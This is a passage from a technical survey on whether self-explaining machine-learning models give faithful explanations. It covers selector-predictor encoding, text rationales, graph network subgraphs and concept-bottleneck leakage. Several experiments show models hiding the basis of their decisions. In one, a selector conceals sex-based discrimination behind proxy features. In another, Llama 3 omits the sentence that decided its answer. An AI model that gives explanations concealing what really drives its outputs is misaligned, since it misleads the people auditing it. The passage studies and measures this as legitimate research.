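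Two radiologists also ranked the four selections for each of 50 x-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. Doctors recognise an enlarged heart by comparing its width with that of the chest, and REAL-X mostly selected areas around the heart's edges. Its average rank was 1.08, where 1 is best. L2X had the same accuracy as REAL-X but ranked last. These rankings measure plausibility, but REAL-X also did best on EVAL-X.

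EVAL-X has weaknesses too. The coin flips in its training almost always leave between 350 and 435 of the 784 pixels visible, so it has effectively never trained on a picture with one visible pixel, and its output for such a picture is an extrapolation. This hardly matters for L2X, because one black pixel couldn't identify a digit anyway, but it is a reason to be cautious about small differences. Puli and colleagues point to an experiment on retinal images in which a badly estimated evaluator scored small selections above the full image. EVAL-X also predicts the true label, not the network's output, so it tests whether the contents of a selection are informative about the label. A large gap between the network's accuracy and the evaluator's is a sign of encoding but doesn't measure faithfulness.

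Finding no accuracy gap is weaker evidence than finding one. In the coin example, an evaluator that sees only the first coin showing heads gives the label "heads" a probability of 0.7, so it predicts "heads", as the predictor does. Both are right 90% of the time. Leaving out the third coin affects only the evaluator's probabilities. Its average log-probability for the true label is −0.44, compared with −0.33 if the selection had included the third coin.

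### Why retraining can miss the code

ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test described earlier, is less suited to finding encoding because its new network trains on inputs that the selector has already altered. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that a retrained evaluator can predict the label from the locations of the removed features instead of from any feature values. For example, a new network trained on pictures that keep only the pixel L2X selected could learn the code, and its high accuracy would make the pixel look like an excellent explanation.

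ROAR deletes the selected features instead of keeping them, but Puli and colleagues use the three coins to prove that this doesn't solve the problem. When the third coin shows heads, the selector keeps the first, so ROAR deletes the first and leaves the other two, which carry no information about the label. By symmetry, the same is true when the third coin shows tails. The retrained network can only guess, so the selection gets the best possible score even though it never includes the third coin, which controls whether the first or second coin predicts the label.

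ROAR detects cruder codes more easily. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, two with colours and two with photographs of cats or dogs. One of the colours determined which photograph set the label. A selector that signalled the label only through the position of the patch it chose scored worse on ROAR than the ideal selection, because the informative patches remained after the selected one was deleted. But a selector that chose the right photograph and omitted the colour scored the same as the ideal selection.

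### Training the predictor separately

If joint training lets the two parts agree on a code, a natural remedy is to train them apart. REAL-X keeps the objective for the selector but trains the predictor on random selections *r*, just as EVAL-X trains its evaluator:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{x,y}\,\mathbb E_{r_i\sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log q_\theta(y\mid m(x,r))\big]$$

The predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it can't learn to associate a black pixel at a particular position with a class. The selector scores well only if it chooses features whose values are informative.

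Jethani and colleagues checked this on three artificial datasets with eleven random features, where the sign of the eleventh decides which of two formulas produces the label. REAL-X selected the eleventh feature for every input. L2X did so for 24% to 62% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and INVASE for 38% to 47%. The second lemma predicts zero, but INVASE's training was imperfect and L2X could sometimes select more features than it needed. On the first dataset, INVASE had an accuracy of 71.3% and REAL-X 70.1%, but under EVAL-X, INVASE scored 66.8% and REAL-X 68.6%. These gaps are small, but they show that a network that omits the deciding feature can have the higher accuracy. REAL-X did select more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections on that dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

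REAL-X's accuracy on the digits is still seven points above its EVAL-X accuracy, although its predictor and the evaluator were trained on the same objective. The selector probably learned to exploit quirks of its own predictor, since it trained against that one network for many rounds.

A more serious limit appears when the selection must be very small. Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X on the cat and dog images and allowed it to select one patch. For every image, it chose the photograph that determined the label and left out the colour, which is encoding by their definition. In a simulation with a similar control feature, it did the same for at least 80% of inputs. The one-feature cap largely explains this, because a selection that doesn't encode the answer needs both the colour and the photograph, and the colour alone predicts the label badly.

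Their alternative, STRIPE-X, therefore penalises encoding directly. It takes the EVAL-X score, in log-probabilities, and subtracts a multiple of the information that the choice of features carries about the label once their values are known:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\; I\big(y;\ \text{the selector chose }v\mid x_v\big)$$

The subtracted term is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode. With a large enough *α*, every selector that encodes scores below every selector that doesn't. Puli and colleagues used an *α* of 20. With two equally common classes, a score below −0.69, the score for pure guessing, is a sign of encoding. REAL-X's one-patch selections scored below that. The method requires learning a second quantity from data, and if *α* is large, a small error in that quantity can make a selector that doesn't encode look like one that does.

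Puli and colleagues also applied the test to explanations by Llama 3, a 2024 language model. They asked it to classify the sentiment of short film reviews and list every word it had relied on. In one review, the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow", and the final sentence either left the adjectives in place or was an instruction to swap them. Llama 3 listed "hollow" when the adjectives stayed in place and "resplendent" when they were swapped. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the right adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied, so a reader relying on these lists would conclude that the final sentence was irrelevant. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

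*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) introduced FRESH, the best-known version of separate training in text classification. An ordinary classifier first reads the whole text, and its attention weights or gradients provide importance scores for the words. A simple rule then uses the scores to select words, for instance by keeping the top 20% or the single best stretch of text. A second classifier trains on the selected words alone. The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the guarantee covers only what the second one receives.

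On film reviews, FRESH reached an F1 score of 0.94 from 30% of the text, against 0.95 for a classifier given the full text and 0.87 for Lei and colleagues' method. On single sentences cut to 20% of their words, its score fell from 0.90 to 0.81. Jain and colleagues also showed people selections from 100 film reviews and asked them to guess the label. They guessed correctly for 92% of FRESH's continuous passages, 88% of those from Lei and colleagues' method, and 84% of randomly chosen passages of the same length. Correctly classifying a review from a selection is therefore only modest evidence that the selection was chosen well.

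FRESH doesn't train its selector to help the final classifier, so training doesn't reward the selector for encoding the answer in its selections. But the classifier can still learn any regularities the selections happen to contain. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict a network's decisions from the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without any words. On film reviews with two classes, they correctly predicted 69.1% of the decisions of Lei and colleagues' method and 54.2% of FRESH's. With four news topics, where guessing gives 25%, the figures were 41.4% and 35.4%. Counts of commas, dashes, capital letters and similar features also predicted the decisions better when taken from the selected words than from the full text.

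These results show that separate training reduces but does not eliminate the information in the pattern. They don't prove that either predictor used such signals. Some patterns may be harmless, for example if reviewers tend to put praise and complaints in different places. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell why FRESH selected a particular passage.

### Adding an opponent

Another approach keeps joint training but adds an adversary to discourage such codes. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call the problem in text degeneration. For instance, a selector could keep the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, or select commas for one class and full stops for the other, leaving out the informative words. They add a second predictor that tries to classify the text from the unselected words, and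 they penalise the selector unless this predictor does worse than the main one by a set margin.

They also tried a selector that first classifies the full text and then chooses words with its own answer as an extra input. The extra input was meant to raise accuracy, but it also makes it easier for the selector to encode the answer in its choice of words. The results for beer reviews, with 10% of the words selected, show both effects. "Precision" here is the share of selected words that human annotators also marked.

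| Network | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' method | 82.05% | 86.14% |
| The same with an opponent | 83.45% | 86.54% |
| Selector that predicts first | 87.10% | 68.37% |
| The same with an opponent | 86.16% | 85.67% |

Accuracy with the full text was 87.59%, so the selector that predicts first loses almost none. Anyone who compared the networks by accuracy would choose it, even though its selections agree least with the annotators', by a wide margin. The opponent restores most of the precision but lowers accuracy by about one point.

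A second experiment makes encoding a more likely explanation for the low precision than disagreement between the network and the annotators about what matters. Yu and colleagues cut reviews down to the sentences about appearance and had a new classifier read only the unselected words. For the selector that predicts first, the classifier reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with 83.1% when words were selected at random. The selector had thus left more useful information behind than random selection did, yet the main predictor was right 87.0% of the time. With the opponent, the new classifier's accuracy was 73.6%.

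An adversarial model that receives only the unselected features misses the same problem that ROAR misses. In the three-coin example, the two unselected coins contain no information about the label, so the penalty would be zero and the selector could keep omitting the third coin.

Researchers have proposed many other remedies for text. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several, such as reducing the information that the selected and unselected words share, or using one encoder for both the selector and the predictor. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* describes the shared encoder as bringing the strongest improvement, which is surprising because FRESH keeps the selector and predictor separate. The paper also cites an argument by Zheng and colleagues that some of these methods are not guaranteed to prevent degeneration.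 It focuses on how selection can create a false correlation in a dataset that had none.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates that mechanism with photographs of boats and islands. Sea and sky are equally common in both classes, so neither indicates the class. But the predictor can still be right every time if the selector shows it a piece of sea from every boat photograph and a piece of sky from every island photograph.

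Their opponent tries to mislead the predictor instead of reading the unselected features. They call the selector Merlin, the predictor Arthur and the opponent Morgana, after a type of proof system in complexity theory. Merlin selects features that lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana selects features from the same picture that lead him to the wrong one. Arthur isn't told who made the selection and may answer "don't know". Under the sea-and-sky code, Morgana could show sky from a boat picture, and Arthur would answer "island". To avoid such errors, he has to answer "don't know" to sea and sky, so Merlin can only get a boat picture classified correctly by showing part of the boat.

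Two measurements on test data then replace accuracy alone. Completeness is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's features, which is the network's ordinary accuracy, taken for the class where it is lower. Soundness is the share on which Morgana fails to trick him into the wrong class. If the error rates are *ε<sub>c</sub>* and *ε<sub>s</sub>*, then

$$\text{average precision}\;\ge\;1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1-\epsilon_c+\kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}$$

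Average precision here means the chance that another input containing the same selected feature belongs to the same class, so it depends on the feature's content and not on the act of selecting it. *B* is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, *α* measures how good Morgana is at finding features compared with Merlin, and *κ* measures a problematic kind of correlation between features. If all three equal 1 and both error rates are 5%, the guaranteed precision is 90%. If nobody measures soundness, *ε<sub>s</sub>* could be 100%, and the guarantee drops to 44%, which is worse than guessing between two equal classes. In that case, we can't infer anything about the selected features from an accuracy of 95%.

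Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a network could use this gap to hide discrimination. They trained a classifier on census records to accept only men, with one feature shown per person, and penalised Merlin for showing "sex". Without a soundness requirement, Merlin showed "education" for men and "working hours" for women, and Arthur continued to discriminate. When they required at least 90% soundness, Merlin showed "sex" again despite the penalty. A larger penalty stopped Merlin from showing it, but accuracy fell to 45%. The game prevents hidden codes but doesn't stop Merlin from using proxies already in the data, so they had first removed marital status and relationship, which both correlate strongly with sex.

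The guarantee also weakens when *κ* is large. Suppose one class contains six pictures, each of a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other class contains a picture of each fruit alone and one picture of all six fish. If Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur is right about 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can fool him only on the other two. Yet each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so the precision is 50%, and *κ* is 6. Nobody knows how to compute *κ* for realistic data, though Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that such patterns would be hard for a selector to exploit. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision never fell below the bound calculated for a small *κ*, but the bound was loose for very small selections, which people would find easiest to read.

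*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the same game to concepts instead of pixels. The theory it draws on still covers only two classes and assumes that *κ* stays below a fixed constant.

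## Graph networks that are accurate while their explanations are unfaithful

A graph network classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, whose atoms are the nodes and whose bonds are the edges. A self-explaining graph network also gives a subgraph as its explanation, such as the group of atoms that supposedly makes a molecule toxic. Many of these networks pair a selector with a predictor, so the selector can encode the answer in its choice of nodes, as it can with pixels or words, even though the explanations are in theory faithful by design.

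### Highlighted subgraphs against random ones

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* tested that claim directly on three architectures. GISST learns an importance score for every edge, with a penalty that keeps most scores low, and shows the highest-scoring edges. ProtGNN compares the whole input graph with learned prototypes. PIGNN makes this comparison node by node and has two versions, PIGNN+P and PIGNN+T, each adapted from a different prototype network for images.

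Two of the datasets contain real chemical compounds. The 2,039 compounds in BBBP are labeled by whether they can cross from the blood into the brain, and the 188 in MUTAG by whether they cause mutations. The other two datasets, Ba2Motif and BaMS, contain 1,000 artificial graphs each. Every Ba2Motif graph is a random graph with either a small house shape or a ring of five nodes attached, and this shape alone determines the class. In BaMS, the class depends on whether exactly two of three shapes are present. The results are averages over five runs.

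Let *𝓔* be the highlighted subgraph of a graph *G* and *𝒞* the rest. The network's prediction is *ŷ* for the full graph, *ŷ*<sup>𝓔</sup> for the highlighted part alone and *ŷ*<sup>𝒞</sup> for the rest alone, and *y* is the true label. The three measures are

$$\mathrm{Unf}=1-\exp\Big(-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Y\mid G)\,\|\,p(Y\mid \mathcal E)\big)\Big)$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}^-=\big|\mathbb 1[\hat y=y]-\mathbb 1[\hat y^{\mathcal E}=y]\big|,\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^+=\big|\mathbb 1[\hat y=y]-\mathbb 1[\hat y^{\mathcal C}=y]\big|$$

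All four datasets have two classes, so each difference in the second line equals 1 exactly when the prediction flips. Averaged over the test graphs, Fid− is the share of predictions that flip when the network receives only the explanation. It measures sufficiency, so lower is better. Fid+ is the share that flip when the network receives the rest of the graph instead. It measures necessity, so higher is better. Unf ("unfaithfulness") is a smoother version of Fid−, based on how far the class probabilities move (KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The whole network, including the selector, processes the reduced graph again, so the architecture does not guarantee a perfect score.

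The experiment also repeated every measurement with random subgraphs of the same size as the explanations. This control is needed because random subgraphs can score as well as the explanations. For ProtGNN on MUTAG, both had an Unf of 0.00, the best possible score.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Fid−: explanation / random (low is good) | Fid+: explanation / random (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
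| Ba2Motif | PIGNN+P | 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.50 |
| Ba2Motif | PIGNN+T | 0.98 | 0.21 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| BBBP | PIGNN+P | 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.22 |
| BBBP | GISST | 0.87 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| MUTAG | GISST | 0.86 | 0.31 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.38 |
| BaMS | PIGNN+P | 0.96 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.54 |

In the first row, the network makes no mistakes, but its explanations are worse than random on both measures. It changed its answer for 59% of the graphs when given only the highlighted subgraph, and for 1% when given everything except that subgraph. Removing the explanation therefore left in place what the network used to tell houses from rings.

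The same architecture beat the random subgraphs on all three measures on BBBP, and GISST did so on MUTAG. Across the 14 combinations of network and dataset that could be evaluated (ProtGNN failed to learn the artificial tasks), the explanations beat random subgraphs on Fid− in 11 cases and on Fid+ in 7. Many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. The explanations are often better than random subgraphs, but nobody could have predicted from the architecture or the accuracy where they would fail. On BBBP, for example, the four networks' accuracies lie between 0.85 and 0.87, while their Fid− ranges from 0.07 to 0.29.

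All four values in the last row of the table are 0.54, with no variation between runs, as one would expect if the network put every incomplete graph in the same class. In that case, the values show how the network treats unfamiliar inputs and very little about its explanations. Putting every graph in one class can't account for the Fid+ of 0.01 on Ba2Motif, where the network still distinguished the two classes without the highlighted part.

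### Faithful to the prototypes?

The paper suggests that the networks' explanations may be faithful to the prototypes and become unfaithful only when they are translated into nodes and edges. If so, the experiment found a fault in the translation, not in the networks' design.

That would still leave users with an unfaithful explanation, since the subgraph is what they see. The defence also doesn't help GISST, which has no prototypes and did worse than random on all three measures on BBBP. There is some evidence against the defence even for prototypes. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, masked the prototypes that mattered most for a class according to ProtGNN and a similar network, PGIB. Masking faithful explanations of the class should have changed the predictions a great deal, but masking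 these prototypes had little effect. Their test concerns whole classes, whereas the original evaluations of both networks covered only explanations of single predictions. Masking a few prototypes might also change predictions little if a network has several interchangeable ones. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival network, GraphOracle, which did better on their test.

### How the rest of the graph reaches the prediction

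For networks that select a subgraph, the unfaithfulness is more puzzling, because the predictor supposedly receives nothing else. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, looked for the leaks. (This is the first of three papers here with Steve Azzolin as lead author. Stefano Teso is an author of all three and of the experiment with random subgraphs, so much of the critical evidence comes from overlapping groups.) They list four features that a design needs to keep the rest of the graph out:

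- The selector gives unimportant edges a score of exactly zero. Many selectors give every edge a score between 0 and 1, so a little information passes along all of them, and a cutoff decides afterwards which edges people see.
- The predictor receives the original features of the nodes. The selector's own internal description of a node already contains information about its neighbours.
- The last step, which combines all nodes into one description of the graph, uses only the nodes in the explanation.
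- Nodes exchange information only with their neighbours, without shortcuts across the graph.

GISST and two other popular networks, GSAT and RAGE, lack the first and third features. On BaMS, GSAT and GISST both reached 100% accuracy, but GSAT scored 35 for faithfulness and GISST scored 25. These scores combine rescaled measures of sufficiency and necessity, so they are more useful for comparing networks than as percentages.

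Adding the missing features had mixed results. On BaMS, exact zeros raised RAGE's faithfulness from 33 to 46 and its accuracy from 96% to 97%, but they lowered GSAT's faithfulness from 35 to 21. On another artificial dataset, GSAT with exact zeros barely learned the task. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 53%, probably because networks are hard to train by small steps when scores can be exactly zero.

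Azzolin and colleagues point out that closing every leak would not be enough, because the selector would still read the whole graph. If someone changes a part that the explanation marks as irrelevant, the selector may pick a different subgraph, and the prediction can change with it.

They also found that Fid+ doesn't distinguish a subgraph that contains only the relevant edges from one padded with irrelevant ones, because it deletes the entire explanation at once. A variant that deletes random edges from the explanation has the same problem. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, that variant's score rose from 18 to 21. The score on their own measure fell from 54 to 34, because it always deletes the same number of edges, and padding makes those edges less likely to include a relevant one.

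### Minimal subgraphs with zero faithfulness

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can favour poor explanations even when nothing leaks. It defines a trivial explanation of a prediction *g*(*G*) as a smallest subgraph *R* of the graph *G* that the network *g* puts in the same class as *G*, so that *g*(*R*) = *g*(*G*).

They prove that GISST, GSAT and several related networks aim for exactly these explanations, assuming perfect accuracy, a selector that either keeps or drops each edge, and a predictor that gives the true label for any graph it receives. The proof is short. The training loss has one term for wrong predictions and another that, under these assumptions, grows with the size of the subgraph. Once all predictions are right, only the size can still come down, so the loss is lowest when the selector shows as little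 as possible without changing the class. (Azzolin and colleagues call them "minimal explanations" in the published version, and claim the result only for some popular networks.)

Their simplest example is a network that answers "yes" if a graph contains at least one edge. Suppose the input is a triangle. Any one of its three edges is a trivial explanation, because a single edge already gets a "yes" and nothing smaller does. To score it, let *a* be the share of changes to the rest of the graph that flip the prediction, and *b* the share of changes to the explanation that do. Then

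$$\mathrm{Suf}=e^{-a},\qquad \mathrm{Nec}=1-e^{-b},\qquad \mathrm{Faith}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Suf}\cdot\mathrm{Nec}}{\mathrm{Suf}+\mathrm{Nec}}$$

As long as the highlighted edge is kept, the answer is "yes" whatever happens to the other two, so *a* = 0 and Suf = 1. If the highlighted edge is removed, the other two remain and the answer is still "yes", so *b* = 0 and Nec = 0. The faithfulness is therefore 2 × 1 × 0 / (1 + 0) = 0. Only an explanation that contains every edge would have a necessity above zero.

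This theorem is less serious than it sounds. The highlighted edge does guarantee the answer, so someone who reads the explanation as "this edge is enough" learns something true. The edge scores zero only because the measure also requires the edge to be necessary, as with the two damning words in the film review.

Another result in the paper is harder to excuse. A second network answers "yes" only if every node has at least one edge. For the triangle, a single edge is again a trivial explanation, since its two end nodes are connected to each other. But the edge no longer guarantees the answer, which becomes "no" if the third node stays and loses both its edges. Whenever both networks answer "yes", they have the same trivial explanations, so the explanations don't reveal which rule a network follows. The explanations for negative answers can be even stranger. In a graph with one connected pair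 and one isolated node, the second network answers "no" because of the isolated node, but any of the three nodes on its own counts as a trivial explanation.

The same paper contains the best theoretical argument for these networks. If the class depends on whether some pattern is present, such as a ring or a particular group of atoms, a trivial explanation of a positive answer is always sufficient, because it contains the pattern, which no change to the rest of the graph can remove. Many chemical tasks are plausibly of this kind. The guarantee does not extend to negative answers, since no subgraph can show that a pattern is missing, or to classes that depend on the whole graph.

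### Explanations with no connection to the task

Those results assume that the predictor labels a subgraph as it would label any other graph. In practice the predictor and selector learn together, and *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows how this assumption can then fail. In its example, graphs consist of red and blue nodes, and the answer is "yes" if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are unconnected and irrelevant to the answer. If the predictor labelled subgraphs correctly, a trivial explanation of a "yes" would be a single blue node, which is at least relevant to the task. But the selector can also count the colours itself and show the violet node for "yes" and the green node for "no", and a predictor that has learned this code is always right.

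They call such explanations degenerate and prove that five published designs, including GSAT, can reach the lowest possible loss with them. The proof assumes that the selector makes clear-cut choices and that a set of nodes, one per class, appears in every graph. It shows that the training loss does not rule out degenerate explanations, but not that training will produce them.

To see how often it does, they trained three networks in the normal way, tuned to give small explanations, and checked the results with a new test. The extension sufficiency test, EST, keeps the explanation *R* and tries many different ways of removing other parts of the graph:

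$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)$$

Here *f* is the whole network and *d* measures the change in its output. In practice, they tried 50 reduced graphs *G′* for each explanation and rejected the explanation if any changed the predicted class.

Suppose a graph has five red nodes, four blue and one green. Asked whether blue nodes outnumber red ones, the network answers "no" and gives the green node as its explanation. Fid− deletes everything except the green node. With no red or blue nodes left, the answer is still "no", so the explanation looks sufficient. EST might instead delete only two red nodes, leaving three red and four blue. The answer then changes to "yes", and the test rejects the explanation. When networks were deliberately trained to give irrelevant explanations, EST rejected about half or more of those explanations on every dataset, while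 Fid+ rejected only about 5% on MUTAG.

The table shows some results for the normally trained networks. The digits are handwritten numerals converted into graphs, and the sentences come from film reviews.

| Task | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | green and violet nodes |
| Red or blue | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | green and violet nodes |
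| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | the digit |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | background |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | the whole sentence |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | emotional words |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | punctuation and common function words |

The three sentence-classification networks differ by only 1.5 points in accuracy, but one highlights the words that express a feeling, one highlights commas and full stops, and one highlights everything. No architecture is good or bad on every task. GSAT found the digits, but in the red-and-blue task, where its accuracy was 100%, EST rejected 59.3% of its explanations, while Fid− rejected only 12.0% of the same explanations.

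EST may reject a faithful explanation, because one changed prediction in 50 attempts is enough for a rejection and some of the reduced graphs may be very unlike the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms because they consider it worse to pass an unfaithful explanation. In the red-and-blue task, if a graph has five blue and four red nodes, only an explanation that includes all five blue nodes is sufficient. EST would therefore reject an explanation containing only a few blue nodes, just as it would reject one containing only green or violet nodes, so the examples were needed to show which networks highlighted irrelevant nodes. EST also can't detect padding, which is why GSAT gets a perfect result for highlighting whole sentences.

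### Designs with a better claim to faithfulness

Azzolin and colleagues prove in *Reconsidering Faithfulness* that for some very expressive ordinary graph networks, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's class is the entire graph, which is useless as an explanation. Networks with a separate selector can in theory give smaller explanations that are strictly faithful, but how to design one that ensures this is still an open problem.

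One approach is to use subgraphs only for what they can express. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* adds a second channel to the network, a simple linear model of the node features whose weights people can read as a rule. On a task like the red-and-blue one, the network learned to rely on the linear channel alone. Its accuracy was 100% with or without the subgraph channel, and 50% without the linear channel. When the task was to find a ring and at least two red nodes, the network used both channels, and removing either one reduced accuracy to 60% or less.

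Ferrini, Longa and colleagues (2024), in *A Self-Explainable Heterogeneous GNN for Relational Deep Learning*, go further and call their network "inherently and genuinely self-explainable", in contrast to the networks that did badly against random subgraphs. Antonio Longa and Andrea Passerini also co-wrote *Reconsidering Faithfulness*, so they know the objections. The network classifies entries in a database, such as patients, by learning which chain of tables to follow. It might go from a patient to their prescriptions, then to the medications in each, and classify the patient from statistics collected along the way, such as whether at least two prescriptions contain at least two medications each.

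The explanation is the chain of tables, which is the same for every patient. That makes the claim more credible than it is for GSAT or GISST, because a choice that never varies can't give the predictor information about an individual case. Ferrini and colleagues also report that their experiments confirmed the explanations' faithfulness. But the chain only shows a doctor which tables the network used, not which of the patient's prescriptions counted or how the network turned the statistics into a diagnosis.

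## Whether concept names and prototype images describe what the network uses

In concept bottlenecks and prototype networks, the explanation shows the exact numbers that the network's last step uses. But when people see a score of 0.7 beside the words "black wings", or a similarity of 3.95 beside a picture of a sparrow's head, they assume that the score was based on the wings or that the network detected a similar head. The architecture does not ensure that either assumption is correct.

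### How a concept score can reveal the class

Suppose a concept bottleneck has to tell crows from ravens using a single concept, "black wings". All these birds have black wings, so the true value of the concept should give only 50% accuracy if the species are equally common. Now suppose the image network gives every crow a score of 0.6 and every raven 0.7. Both scores round to "present", so the concept prediction is right for every photograph. But the last step can compute 100 × (score − 0.65), which is −5 for a crow and +5 for a raven, and identify the correct species with 99% confidence. The explanation is "black wings" in both cases, although the network must have detected some other difference, perhaps in the beak, and encoded it in the score.

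*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) illustrates concept leakage with a network that learns two yes/no concepts and has to output whether at least one of them is present. If the first concept is absent, the answer depends on the second. The network could therefore give the first concept a score of 0.1 when both are absent and 0.3 when only the second is present, so the first concept's score also carries information about the second. Such leakage appears as extra structure in the distribution of the scores.

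Joint training minimises the concept loss and the class loss together, so leakage can lower the total loss. Suppose every crow and raven starts with a score of 0.99 for a concept that both species have. The concept loss, which is the negative logarithm of the score when the concept is present, is then 0.010 per photograph. The class loss is 0.693, the value for guessing between two classes. If the crows' score falls to 0.98, the average concept loss rises by only 0.005, but the last step can now separate the species and bring the class loss close to zero. The concept loss would need a weight of more than 130 to stop this change from lowering the total loss, and even then a smaller gap between the scores would lower it.

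Choosing between models by accuracy therefore favours leakage. A developer who compared this network with one whose scores reflected only wing colour would see 100% accuracy for the first and 50% for the second. Checking the concept predictions wouldn't help, because both networks would get them all right.

### Useful scores from useless concepts

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They used Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays and ten clinical concepts, but trained each network with only one concept. For comparison, they trained a predictor on that concept's true value. If a concept score contains only what its name implies, the network shouldn't do much better than this predictor. The table gives the typical error in the severity grade.

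| Training | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Removing nine of the ten concepts barely raised the error of the jointly trained networks. With one of the concepts, a predictor given the true value had an error of 0.80, but the joint network had an error of only 0.44. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that such a network has no real bottleneck. Sequentially and independently trained networks had errors close to those of the predictor given true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues consider independent training possibly the only sound option. But the sequential networks had a slightly lower error than that predictor for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the tenth, so some extra information probably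 got through there too.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, confirmed this using concepts that should have been useless for the task. They removed all 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits, leaving equal numbers of odd and even digits. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so neither was true of any remaining image. They first trained the concept network without any information about the task, then trained a second network to predict from the concept scores whether the digit was odd or even. The second network's accuracy was 69% instead of the expected 50%.

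The leakage comes from using scores instead of yes-or-no answers. It can't come from joint training, because the class labels had no influence on these scores. A score depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and a 9, for instance, probably lies closer to it than a 0. The scores for "4" correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the pictures varied, and position along that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains the leakage the same way, but geometrically. The concept network projects the data onto fewer dimensions, and the projection preserves some of the data's structure even when the concepts are uninformative or empty.

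Concepts can support accurate classification even when they have no meaning to people. Mahinpei and colleagues generated concepts by dividing the space of pixel values with random planes and recording which side of each plane a picture fell on. Nobody could give these concepts sensible names. With one random concept, the scores predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 59.2% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 82.7% with ten concepts and 92.4% with 100, compared with 99% for a network that received the pixels directly. A developer who attached plausible names to the 100 concepts could have presented the model as readable and reported 92% accuracy.

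Leakage accounts for only 14 points of that 92%. The true yes-or-no values of the 100 random concepts already allowed 78.3% accuracy, because knowing which side of many planes a picture lies on reveals roughly where it is. Both figures are well above 50%, so good accuracy from a set of concepts is weak evidence that their names have anything to do with the task. As Mahinpei and colleagues point out, a network's score for "increased tremors" can predict Parkinson's disease even if increased tremors and Parkinson's aren't strongly correlated in the data.

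The amount of leakage can also depend on technical choices unrelated to the concepts. In an artificial task with three mutually exclusive concepts, the true concepts allowed an accuracy of 74.5%. A sequentially trained network reached 95.9% when its concept scores could take any value and 89.5% when a function limited them to between 0 and 1. The unrestricted network identified the right concept only 87.0% of the time, less often than it got the task right, even though its answers were supposed to be based on the concepts.

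A concept variable can also match its labels and still respond to the wrong part of the picture. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to see which pixels affected the concept "wing pattern" in the bird network, and found that the whole bird did. The maps for "leg color" did not highlight the leg. Independent training didn't solve this. That makes sense because all birds of a species share the same concept labels in these data, so any feature that identifies the species also predicts its wing pattern. This evidence is weaker than the x-ray evidence because saliency maps are post-hoc explanations and have their own faithfulness problems. Margeloiu and colleagues concede that saliency maps may be a poor tool for studying concept bottlenecks.

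### Measuring leakage

Comparing a score with the true concept also gives a formal definition of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes task leakage, on the left below, from inter-concept leakage, on the right:

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),\qquad I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j)$$

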